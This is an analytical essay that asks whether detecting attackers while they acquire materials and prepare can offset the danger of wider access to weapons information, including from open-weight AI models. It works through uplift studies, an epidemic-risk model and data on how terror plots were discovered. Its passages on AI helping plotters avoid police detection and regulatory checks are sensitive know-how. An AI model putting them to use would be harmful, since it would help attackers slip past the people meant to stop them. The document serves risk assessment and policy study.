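# Can catching attackers while they acquire materials and prepare make up for wider access to dangerous information?

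## What is the argument, and who relies on it?

The detection argument holds that monitoring acquisition and preparation offsets the danger added by wider access to dangerous information, such as instructions for making bombs, poisons or disease agents. Acquisition means obtaining the materials, equipment or access that an attack needs. Preparation covers everything else an attacker does beforehand, such as building, practising and scouting a target. Supporters of the argument accept that dangerous information can help an attacker. They argue that a person who has read the instructions must still buy materials, build something, test it and get it to a target, and that sellers, neighbours, police or officials can notice this activity and stop it.

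People have made versions of the argument about printed manuals, the internet and, most recently, AI systems that can explain a procedure and answer questions about it. If the argument is right, governments can leave most information unrestricted and put their effort into sales controls, laboratory security and tip lines. The case for restricting information or holding back some AI models is stronger if the argument is wrong, or right only for some kinds of attack, even though restriction harms research and free speech.

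### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Information alone does not make an attack. Whoever has it must take further steps in the physical world.
2. Those steps leave traces.
3. Someone who can recognise a trace sees it before the attack.
4. That person, or someone they alert, acts on it and stops the plot.
5. Therefore wider access to information adds much less danger than the information by itself would suggest.

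Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe a case in which all four premises held. A French far-right extremist travelled to Ukraine in 2015 and offered a serviceman money for rifles and explosives. The serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead under its control and arrested the buyer at the Polish border in May 2016. The buyer had planned 15 attacks, on targets including mosques, synagogues and infrastructure, to coincide with that summer's European football championship. He wanted finished weapons and didn't need a manual, so the case doesn't show what instructions would have added.

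Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second depends on the kind of attack, since some require little that is unusual. The third contains two conditions, recognition and timing, and it is easy to grant one and forget the other. A purchase record found after an explosion may be enough to convict the bomber, but it comes too late for interdiction, which means stopping a plot before the attack by arrest or by cutting off what it needs. The fourth premise requires someone with the authority and time to follow up a warning.

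Even if all four premises are true of many plots, the conclusion follows only if detection stops enough plots to make up for the extra attempts and successes that wider access brings about.

### The stages of an attack

A plot leaves different traces as it progresses. The stages below are a simplification, because real plotters skip some, repeat others and run several at once.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Traces it can leave | Who might see them |
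|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Decides to attack | Threats, boasts or hints to others (leakage) | Family, friends, online contacts |
| Learning | Reads, watches, asks questions | Manuals, search records, requests for advice | Advisers, online services, police with a warrant |
| Acquisition | Obtains materials, equipment or access | Orders, payments, thefts, border crossings | Sellers, banks, customs officers |
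| Making | Builds or produces the weapon | Waste, smells, accidents, injuries | Neighbours, landlords, hospitals |
| Practice | Tries out the weapon or the plan | Noise, damage, failed trials | Passers-by, landowners |
| Positioning | Scouts the target, moves into place | Repeated visits, travel, camera footage | Guards, staff, police |
| Attack | Carries it out | The attack itself | Everyone, too late to prevent it |

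Writers on biological weapons use similar sequences. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a "biorisk chain" that runs from a malicious or misguided intention to a biological idea, then to data such as a pathogen's genome, then to a live agent, which the attacker must culture, test and disperse. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists similar steps as tasks on which to test a model: generating ideas, acquiring materials and equipment, designing the weapon, releasing it, and carrying out biological research autonomously. Both lists record what an attacker has to do, but neither was designed to show what an onlooker could see at each step.

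At the learning stage there is plenty of time to intervene, but the evidence is weak because most people who read about explosives or pathogens don't intend to attack anyone. Acting on it produces many false positives, meaning innocent people or purchases flagged as suspicious. By the positioning stage the evidence may be overwhelming and the remaining time very short. Acquisition falls between these stages, which helps explain why so much of the argument depends on it. A purchase is a definite act, usually involves a second person, and often comes well before the attack.

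### Hard to do, or likely to be noticed?

The detection argument depends on the claim that making a weapon gets noticed. That claim is often made alongside another, that making a weapon is hard, but either can be true without the other. Difficulty depends on the attacker's abilities and resources, while detection depends on what other people see and do. Someone may struggle for months in a shed and fail without ever coming to anybody's attention. Someone else may find the task simple but buy a precursor (a product with ordinary uses that can also go into a weapon) from a shopkeeper who rings the police.

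Better information affects difficulty and detection differently. A source that explains a procedure and corrects mistakes makes the task easier, almost by definition, but it does not by itself make the shopkeeper less alert. Detection therefore appears to provide a second defence that still works when the task becomes easier, whereas anyone who relies on difficulty alone has reason to worry about every improvement in what the public can learn.

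The second line depends partly on the first. Harder tasks take longer and require more purchases, failed trials and requests for help, each of which could expose the attacker. In 1996, two Massachusetts boys aged 11 and 14 badly burned themselves trying to follow instructions from the internet for making an incendiary, and federal investigators took part in the inquiry. Accidents like this can alert investigators, and clearer instructions would mean fewer of them. So information that makes a task easier can also leave fewer signs for sellers and police to notice, even if they do nothing differently.

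### From printed manuals to open-weight models

The case of the two boys comes from an official inquiry prompted by the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. Within hours of the bombing, someone posted directions online for making a similar bomb. That June, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed outlawing the teaching of bomb-making when the teacher intends or knows that a crime will follow. The Senate agreed, but House and Senate negotiators removed the ban from the final bill and told the Attorney General to study the problem first.

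The US Department of Justice (1997) reported on the availability of bomb-making information. In what it called a cursory search of the Library of Congress, its committee found at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject. It also found more than 110 titles on a single website. Some of the relevant books were underground manuals, and others were written for soldiers, farmers, road builders and engineers. The committee concluded that anyone who wanted detailed instructions could easily get them.

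It was less clear how much harm the instructions had done. Criminal investigators' files showed that many bombers had possessed manuals, which is strong circumstantial evidence of use but seldom proof. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms counted at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996 in which investigators recovered literature that the suspects had taken from the internet. Bombing incidents rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, according to an FBI survey. Nobody had compared that rise with the spread of manuals, and the department admitted that it had no data on what share, if any, the manuals explained. Both agencies nevertheless expected published instructions to keep helping attackers.

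Congress had not asked whether attackers would be caught while preparing, but the department's examples bear on that question. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and after the murder of a federal judge by bomb, investigators found manuals that nobody had connected with a plot in time. In Oklahoma in 1995, the FBI arrested three people who had begun building a bomb from a manual and were considering two civil-rights organisations as targets. In Minnesota, it arrested members of a tax-protest group who had learned to make a poison from a mail-order pamphlet and were still deciding whom to use it on. Canadian border officials turned back a man carrying a poison and several guns because he also had a large amount of cash. These cases show that such people are sometimes, but not always, caught while preparing. The department chose them to show that criminals use manuals, so they can't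 be used to estimate how often preparation is detected.

The department concluded that the law left little scope to restrict dangerous information. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most publication of truthful information, even if someone could use it to do harm. In the department's view, the government could punish people for passing on instructions only if they had criminal intent or knew that a particular recipient planned a crime. Congress eventually enacted a law along those lines, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) recounts its passage, which stretched over three Congresses. General publication remained lawful, so the public had to be protected in some other way, and catching people as they prepared was an obvious candidate. In this sense, the United States came to depend on something like the detection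 argument largely because it could not ban most publication, and nobody had measured how well detection worked.

AI has reopened the question, most sharply over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and six smaller versions under a permissive licence. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), this meant that no single US laboratory's release decisions could control access to capable reasoning models. In July 2026 another Chinese developer, Moonshot, announced its much larger Kimi K3, and it published the weights eleven days later. The same paper cautions that fewer people can use a model of that size than can download it, because running it takes hardware and technical work that many would-be users can't manage. Smaller derived models are easier to run.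 Developers can't recall a released model, just as publishers couldn't recall the manuals of the 1990s, so people who favour release, or think it can't be stopped, have to rely on stopping attackers at a later stage.

### Who relies on it now

Much of the current debate uses the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a technology adds beyond that from existing sources, after existing defences are counted. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues based a framework for judging open models on this idea. Detection is one of the defences to count. If a control on sales would stop an attacker who worked from a library book, it may well stop one who worked from an AI model, and an assessment that ignored the control would overstate the risk the model adds.

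*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin and colleagues, including Kapoor and Bommasani, applies the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It begins with the baseline, meaning what was already available without these models. An early study by Soice and colleagues had small groups of students without scientific training use chatbots to plan a biological attack, and concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. The study had no comparison group with internet access alone, so it could not separate what the chatbots contributed from what a search engine would have. Two later studies, by the RAND Corporation with 45 participants and by OpenAI with 100, included that comparison. Neither found a statistically significant uplift, the term for an increase in a person's ability to do harm over the baseline.

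Their second argument is that getting information is only an early step toward an attack. An attacker also needs equipment, materials and laboratory skill, and the paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. So the likelihood of an attack may stay low even if language models improve access to information.

The first of these arguments is dated because it rests on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which later systems have far surpassed. The second holds up better, but it gives little support to the detection argument, because a lack of equipment or skill can hinder attackers without anyone noticing them. Peppin and colleagues mention, as background, that governments and laboratories monitor certain biological materials and synthesis techniques. They also report that they know of no empirical study linking access to information through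 language models with the later steps of an attack. The effect of those steps therefore remains unmeasured, both for people who find them reassuring and for people who do not.

AI developers make related assumptions in their safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. The plainest example is in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta writes that when it assesses a model, it may consider an attacker's ability to overcome barriers "such as access to compute, restricted materials, or lab facilities". The framework covers only marginal risk, meaning outcomes that attackers could not already bring about without general-purpose AI, and it applies to both open and closed releases. The more weight Meta gives to these barriers, the less a model appears to contribute to an attack, and the easier it becomes to justify releasing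 the model openly, after which nobody can withdraw it.

The two claims overlap in the case of "restricted materials", which are hard to get because a seller or licensing official is supposed to check who wants them. Laboratory access can work the same way when a laboratory vets and supervises its staff. The barrier to computing power is mostly cost. Meta's sentence lists all three as barriers and does not require the company to ask whether the checks behind them work.

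The phrase "may take into account" also lets the company decide how much the barriers should count. Such wording is common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18 per cent, and most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" at important decision points. An outsider reading such documents would struggle to tell whether a favourable judgement rested on the model's limits or on an assumption about shops and laboratories.

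The Frontier Model Forum comes closer to the detection argument itself. In a 2025 brief, it warns that information may not be enough for someone without laboratory access or dangerous materials. It advises developers to consider the whole supply chain of an attack, including existing downstream protections, many of which have nothing to do with AI. But the Forum also considers whether a model could weaken those protections. It counts help with acquiring materials among the signs that a model may have crossed a danger threshold, and suggests that experiments could examine whether a model helps an attacker avoid detection by the police. Under this approach, developers would test the second and third premises for each new model.

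The brief also reproduces the thresholds that member companies were using in May 2025, and one of them shows how easily detection is left out. Anthropic's threshold was based on what people with a basic scientific background could achieve with full access to a model, assuming they had funding and up to a year to work. Somebody might notice their purchases or experiments during that year. The threshold measures what they could do if left alone, which is a sensible thing for a developer to measure, but it doesn't account for the chance of detection.

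### Doubts about the barriers

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, is more cautious. It says some experts think that acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures still hold novices back, but it does not treat that view as settled. It describes AI's effect on the overall level of biological and chemical risk as substantially uncertain, partly because of material barriers. A model can score well on a knowledge test while its effect on an actual weapons project remains unknown.

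Better evidence is hard to get. Weapons treaties and national security laws limit what researchers may try, so they study harmless stand-in tasks, and much of the data on real programmes is secret. The available evidence suggests that AI assistance is becoming more capable. One study found that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. In a more recent trial, models without safeguards gave substantial help, beyond what the internet alone provided, with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues also note that AI systems can offer guidance on regulatory obstacles as well as technical ones, which is directly relevant to the checks that the third premise depends on. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.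 These developers did not rely solely on laboratories and suppliers to stop attackers.

Kempkey and colleagues, writing in August 2026, go furthest in accepting the barriers while doubting that they will last. They argue that knowledge has rarely been the only thing holding terrorists back. Decades of freely available bomb manuals produced no surge in sophisticated attacks, which they attribute to the difficulty of carrying them out. The history is suggestive, but it can't establish this explanation on its own, because sophisticated attacks would also be rare if the police caught most plotters or if hardly anyone tried. They themselves note that many groups avoid mass killing for fear of losing local support.

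They forecast changes in both the difficulty of an attack and the chance of detecting it. They expect AI agents, which carry out chains of tasks with little supervision, to make it easier to go from planning an attack to executing it. In laboratory settings, such agents already design chemical procedures and operate robotic equipment. They also observe that a plotter who seeks advice from another person risks exposure to informants or surveillance with every conversation, whereas an AI system can give similar advice without a second person learning of the plot. That removes a trace at the learning stage, though a developer who hosts the model may have a record of the exchange.

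Kempkey and colleagues think the later controls still provide some protection. AI agents cannot yet get past purchase screening or strong physical security on their own, and they are worst at putting a weapon in place. As agents improve, Kempkey and colleagues judge it likely that both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed will rise, with greater severity a realistic possibility. Their confidence is moderate, applies only to the direction of change, and depends on non-state groups getting access to capable systems. Their model of expected harm multiplies attempts, success rate and severity. It has no separate term for detection, which is included in the success rate along with skill, luck and everything else that affects whether an attack succeeds.

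## How much extra danger can detection cancel out?

Separating detection from the rest of an attacker's success rate takes one more term. Let *A* be the number of people who try to mount an attack in a given year, *s* the share of them who could finish if everyone left them alone, and *d* the share of those able people whom somebody stops first. Then:

completed attacks = *A* × *s* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 500 people attempt an attack and a fifth of them could finish. Without detection, 100 plots would succeed. If police and others stop 80 per cent of those, 20 succeed.

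Better information can raise *A*, because more people think they can carry out an attack, and *s*, because more of them are right. Let *k* be the factor by which the product of *A* and *s* grows. If *k* is 2 and *d* stays at 80 per cent, 40 attacks succeed instead of 20. Successful attacks would also double if *d* stayed at 10 per cent or 99 per cent, because at any fixed detection rate they grow in proportion to the number of able attackers.

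If detection stops a steady 80 per cent of plotters, 100 additional capable plotters bring 20 more attacks rather than 100. The detection argument is right in the weaker sense that detection reduces the danger added by wider access to information. But the public is still worse off than before, and detection has to improve to cancel the increase altogether.

### The break-even condition

Write *d*′ for the new detection rate that would keep completed attacks where they were:

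*k* × *A* × *s* × (1 − *d*′) = *A* × *s* × (1 − *d*)

*A* and *s* drop out, which leaves:

*d*′ = 1 − (1 − *d*)/*k*

To cancel out the extra danger, the share of able attackers who escape detection has to fall by the same factor as their number rises. If 80 per cent are caught at first, 90 per cent must be caught when their number doubles and 96 per cent when it rises fivefold.

| Share of able attackers stopped now | Needed if their number doubles | Needed if it rises fivefold | Needed if it rises tenfold |
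|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| 95% | 97.5% | 99% | 99.5% |

The bottom row has the smallest increase, from 95 to 97.5 per cent, but achieving it means catching half of the plotters who got past a system that already stops 19 out of 20. Those plotters are presumably the hardest to find.

A government may accept some increase in the expected number of attacks. If the number of able attackers rises from two a year to four and police still stop 95 per cent of them, the expected rate rises from one attack every ten years to one every five. Some governments might accept that increase for knife attacks, but none would for attacks with a contagious virus. The formula doesn't reflect this difference because it counts attacks, not deaths.

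### How large is the increase?

For biology, estimates of *k* vary a good deal with what researchers measured. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use large language models with novices who had only the internet. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is a large effect on knowledge, but the tasks did not require participants to make anything.

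*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI helped novices carry out laboratory tasks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that 5.2 per cent of participants with AI completed all three core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. About nine of the 153 participants succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

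It also tested models now well out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) went through the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 do better, so while a *k* of about 1 may have been right for novices in the summer of 2025, it is a poor guess today.

A large improvement at one step need not increase attacks by the same proportion. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of the internet group. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled the forecast risk. When they imagined half of the participants succeeding, the forecast was 1.3 per cent. It makes sense that risk would rise less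 than skill, because an attack involves more than laboratory work. The forecasts also covered accidental outbreaks, which have little to do with novices' skills.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) got a larger number when they surveyed 46 experts for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, which o3 has since done.

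Taken as rough values of *k*, these forecasts run from about 2 to 5, so a detection rate of 80 per cent would have to rise to between about 90 and 96 per cent to offset the increase. The values are rough because the forecasters were estimating outbreaks, not attempts, so their numbers already include any effect they expected AI to have on the chance of getting caught.

### Several chances to stop a plot

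A single *d* doesn't show the stage at which attackers are stopped. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of attackers are stopped while learning, 40 per cent of those remaining are stopped while acquiring materials, and 30 per cent of those still remaining are stopped during practice. The share who get through all three stages is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38 per cent, so about 62 per cent are stopped.

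If better information reduces the number of purchases and failed attempts, so that the middle chance of detection falls from 40 to 10 per cent, the share of attackers who get through becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 57 per cent, and the share stopped drops to 43 per cent. Completed attacks rise by half, even though the number of attackers and their ability to finish haven't changed. If the number of able attackers doubles at the same time, completed attacks triple.

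Better detection elsewhere could make up the loss. The practice stage would have to stop 53 per cent of the people who reach it instead of 30. Alternatively, if attackers now consulted a hosted model (one that runs on its developer's servers), the developer might see their questions and report them. This new check would have to stop a third of the attackers to bring completed attacks back to the old level.

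Multiplying the probabilities for each stage in this way assumes that a stage either succeeds or fails. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which builds staged models of computer attacks, acknowledges that this omits partial failures, which can make a later step, such as evading defences, less likely to work. The stages of a physical plot can be linked in a similar way. A shopkeeper may find an order odd and do nothing, then remember it when a police officer visits about something else.

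### When the police run out of time

So far *d* has been a fixed percentage, regardless of the number of plots. Suppose instead that the police can stop at most 80 plots a year. With 100 able plotters, 20 get through, and with 200, 120 do. Doubling the number of plots therefore produces six times as many attacks, and the detection rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent even though the police still stop 80 plots. To hold attacks at 20, they would need the capacity to stop 180 plots, more than twice what they had.

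A fixed limit on how many plots police can stop is an extreme assumption. Forces can move staff from other work and deal with the most dangerous cases first, and a seller's automatic check can handle extra orders with little extra work. How near real forces are to their limits depends on staffing and on how they rank warnings. But a limit can let more attacks through even when the number of plotters stays the same, because wider access brings more false positives, which officers have to spend time ruling out. If this cuts the number of plots police can stop from 80 in 100 to 60, the number of attacks that get through doubles from 20 to 40.

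### Are capable attackers harder to catch?

Arrest records include everyone the police caught, competent or not, while the *d* in the formula covers only people who could have carried out an attack. Suppose there are 100 plotters, and 20 have the skill to succeed. The police catch 76 of the 80 unskilled plotters, because the carelessness that would ruin the weapon also exposes them, but only 4 of the 20 skilled ones. The overall detection rate is 80 per cent, but 16 attacks go ahead. If the police had caught 80 per cent of the skilled plotters, only four would have.

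The effect of better information on these numbers depends on what plotters learn from it. Suppose 20 of the careless plotters gain the necessary technical skill but remain as careless as before. The police still catch 19 of them, so attacks rise only from 16 to 17 even though the number of able attackers has doubled. That is about as good a result as supporters of the detection argument could hope for. If those 20 also learn to be as discreet as the experts, attacks rise to 32.

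In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) addresses the problem for biological attacks. He argues that people who succeed at difficult laboratory work because they are unusually capable or determined should also do better than average against the other obstacles, including the police, but that there is no reason to expect this of people who succeed mostly by luck. He warned his reviewers that a model with many stages tends to give too low an answer when people estimate each stage as though for an average attacker.

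Not all the reviewers accepted the connection. One pointed out that the person who handles the science "may be terrible at operational security issues". Another thought the two were too intertwined to estimate separately. No experiment has resolved the question, and a laboratory trial can't, because its participants don't have to avoid the police.

### People who never start, and people who give up

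Detection also deters some attacks, and these never appear in arrest figures. If 150 capable people would attack without any checks, and the risk of arrest deters 50 of them, 100 plots remain. If police stop 80 of those, the recorded prevention rate is 80 per cent, but the checks have prevented 130 of 150 attacks, or 87 per cent. Some of that deterrence could disappear if an AI system persuades people that the task is easy.

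The number of arrests overstates the number of attacks prevented, because some of the people the police arrest would have dropped the plan anyway. If that were true of 30 of the 80, the arrests would have prevented 50 attacks.

Righetti estimates that roughly half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. He bases this on terrorist case studies and a survey, and uses figures on diets and gym membership as a sanity check. At that rate, of those prepared to spend a month on a biological weapon, about 32 per cent would last three months and 8 per cent a year, though the one-year figure could be anywhere from 2 to 30 per cent. He suggests that many would turn to something easier, such as conventional explosives. AI would therefore have to help novices succeed within three to six months to make a large difference, because few would still be trying after that.

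Shortening a project also leaves less time for anyone to notice it. Suppose that attackers run a 10 per cent risk of being stopped in each month of work. Over a year, 28 per cent would avoid being stopped, and if 8 per cent had the patience to continue, about 2 per cent would finish. Over three months, 73 per cent would avoid being stopped and 32 per cent would persist, so about 23 per cent would finish. Cutting the work from a year to three months would multiply completed projects by about ten, so speed may matter as much as skill. The monthly risk is invented, and Righetti does not link detection to the length of a project.

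### Righetti's model of epidemic attacks

Righetti's own model is the fullest published attempt to quantify these terms. It covers attacks in which one to five people, acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or state, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He divides the world's potential attackers into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else with enough money for the equipment. He estimates six parameters and compares today's baseline with a scenario in which AI can coach people well in both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack.

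| Parameter | Baseline (biology PhDs / science graduates / others) | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Unchanged |
| Share able to make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% / 1% / 0.05% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
| Share of those able to overcome real-world obstacles | 65% / 26% / 26% | Unchanged |
| People per million who would try in a year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
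| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Unchanged |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Unchanged |

The first three parameters determine the number of people who could carry out such an attack, which rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The first five together determine the annual probability of an epidemic, which rises from 0.15 per cent to 1.05 per cent. The probability rises only sevenfold while the number of capable people rises elevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less inclined to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

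A good part of the sevenfold rise depends on a guess about motivation rather than on skill. Righetti assumed that people without doctorates would be twice as likely to try once they knew that AI improved their chances. Without that assumption, multiplying his central values gives an annual probability of about 0.7 per cent.

The third parameter, operational success, is the closest thing in the model to 1 − *d*. It is the share of technically able people who would also get hold of materials, set up a working laboratory, avoid the police and release the virus. Righetti's summary table reverses its meaning, labelling it as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", with 67 per cent for biology PhDs and 33 per cent for the rest. In the body he defines the parameter as success, gives 65 and 26 per cent, and explains that PhDs do better because they have more plausible reasons for their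 work. The arithmetic confirms the body's version. Treating the figures as success rates gives about 98,000 capable people, near his simulated 89,000, while treating them as capture rates gives about 233,000.

The figures mean that obstacles stop 35 per cent of plotters with PhDs and 74 per cent of those without. Detection accounts for only part of this, since a plotter whose laboratory doesn't work also counts as stopped.

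The evidence behind the parameter is thin. Righetti found a database of 581 attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 45 per cent succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 succeeded. He also used studies of leakage and time to arrest, a survey, and more distant comparisons such as plots to assassinate US presidents and high-value heists. From these he estimated a success rate of around 20 per cent for novices in general, which he raised for those already able to do the laboratory work.

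The size of the upward adjustment is unclear because the adjusted figure is 50 per cent in the text but 26 per cent in the table below it. If 50 per cent is used for both groups of non-PhDs, his central values would give an annual probability of nearly 2 per cent in the AI scenario, almost double the published result.

Righetti deliberately kept this parameter the same in the scenario where AI helps to plan the attack. He expected coaching to help people past the obstacles, but he also expected the newly capable group to have less natural ability than the few who could manage without AI, and he assumed that the two effects would roughly cancel. As in the case of the careless plotters, the answer is somewhere between 17 and 32 attacks. The unchanged figure is an assumption about detection, so it isn't evidence that AI leaves detection unaffected.

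If the assumption is right, the break-even condition implies that to cancel the sevenfold rise, the obstacles would have to stop 91 per cent of biology PhDs, up from 35 per cent, and 96 per cent of everyone else, up from 74 per cent. Righetti has a further scenario in which AI also helps to identify a more dangerous virus. The annual probability rises only a little more, to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year. To bring expected deaths back to the baseline, the obstacles would have to stop about 99 per cent of the non-PhDs.

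### How much weight the numbers can bear

Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were lower than Righetti's, especially for the AI scenario.

| Annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack | Baseline (90% range) | With AI coaching (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
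| All 11 reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| The six experts alone, median | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

The experts' median estimates imply a threefold rise in danger, and Righetti's imply a sevenfold one. If detection starts at 80 per cent, it would have to reach 93 per cent to cancel out the threefold rise and 97 per cent to cancel out the sevenfold one. The ranges are far wider than the gap between the medians. Righetti's range for the AI scenario spans a factor of 85, and some pairs of reviewers gave ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap.

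The broad agreement between the medians is also less reassuring than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning before they answered. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* warns that experts who receive a finished model may drift towards its numbers. In a small test described in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), researchers replaced three estimates in a scenario with false ones, and the expert who reviewed it leaned towards the original value each time. But they had told the expert to look out for false values, which Righetti's reviewers had no reason to do.

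Experts have both overestimated and underestimated AI on these questions. Before the 2025 laboratory trial, the median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed, but 5.2 per cent did. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 40 per cent. Most participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that AI would not match the top virologists at troubleshooting until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025.

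The same survey comes closest to testing whether new controls could cancel the added danger. When the experts imagined that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median estimate of the annual epidemic risk rose from 0.3 to 1.25 per cent. They then estimated the risk with two measures in place. One was a legal requirement for synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA check what customers order and who they are. The other required developers to keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against users who try to bypass their safeguards. With both measures, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent. The experts therefore thought that controls could cancel most of the added risk, but their estimate combines a check on acquisition with limits on access to the information itself.

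## How have planned attacks been discovered?

The closest available evidence on *d*, the share of able attackers who are stopped, comes from collections of real plots. Researchers compile these from court files, news reports and official statements, and note how each plot was discovered. The collections are also relevant to the third premise of the detection argument, because they record whether a seller, a relative, an informant or a police officer working on another matter was the first to notice something.

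### The first clue

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 plots against US targets between 1999 and 2009, using only public sources. It included plots intended to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Attackers carried out 18 of the plots, and the other 68 ended before an attack. For each of the 68, the researchers looked for the initial clue, the first report that gave officials a reasonable suspicion of what was coming.

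More than 80 per cent of these clues came from law enforcement or the public. Federal agencies supplied 20, state and local police 15, and the public 20. Intelligence work, such as intercepting communications, produced 13, or 19 per cent.

In 29 of the 68 cases, the clue was a report of a specific plot. Twelve were tips from the public, including some from the plotters' own associates. Another twelve came about because a plotter tried to recruit someone who was an undercover agent or an informant. Three plotters revealed themselves by looking for partners online, and two by threatening their targets directly. Links to known suspects or to earlier acts of terrorism exposed a further 17 plots, and reports of suspicious behaviour exposed 10. Criminal investigations uncovered the remaining 12, and half of those investigations were into routine matters such as a traffic stop or a parole violation.

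Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, reached a similar result with a larger collection of 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans at home and abroad between 1987 and October 2010. Outside intervention stopped 128 of them, including 89 domestic ones. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public played a part in 66 of those 89, or 74 per cent. Intercepted calls and online monitoring contributed to 11, and chance encounters with police to eight. Some plots are counted in more than one category. Dahl argues that these cases contradict the usual explanation for intelligence failure, that agencies hold the necessary facts but don't connect them. Most of the domestic plots failed because somebody told the authorities what a particular group was planning. Strom and colleagues likewise found that links to other investigations or to existing intelligence triggered the full investigation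 in only three of their 68 cases.

In one of Dahl's cases, a group of men took a video of their weapons training to an electronics shop in January 2006 to have it copied. An employee saw the men in the video firing what looked like automatic rifles. He talked it over with his family and told his managers and the police the next day. The FBI placed two informants in the group. It arrested the men in May 2007, more than a year into the investigation, after two of them tried to buy machine guns from one of the informants. A court later convicted five of the men of conspiring to kill soldiers at the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey.

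### Conversations and purchases

That gap between discovery and arrest is common. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by the University of Maryland terrorism-studies consortium START, records the stage at which each plot was discovered and the stage it had reached when it ended. START had enough information to do this for 114 of 121 plots between 1993 and 2017.

| Stage at discovery | Plots | Ended before implementation | Reached implementation |
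|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating the intention | 61 | 49 | 12 |
| Acquiring capability | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Practice and training | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plan laid out | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Implementation | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| After an arrest for something else | 3 | 3 | 0 |

More than half of the plots were discovered because the plotters communicated their intentions, and 11 per cent were discovered while the plotters were acquiring the means. Thirty plots ended while the plotters were trying to acquire capability, but the authorities already knew about 21 of those from something the plotters had communicated earlier. An arrest during a purchase is therefore weak evidence that the purchase led to the plot's discovery.

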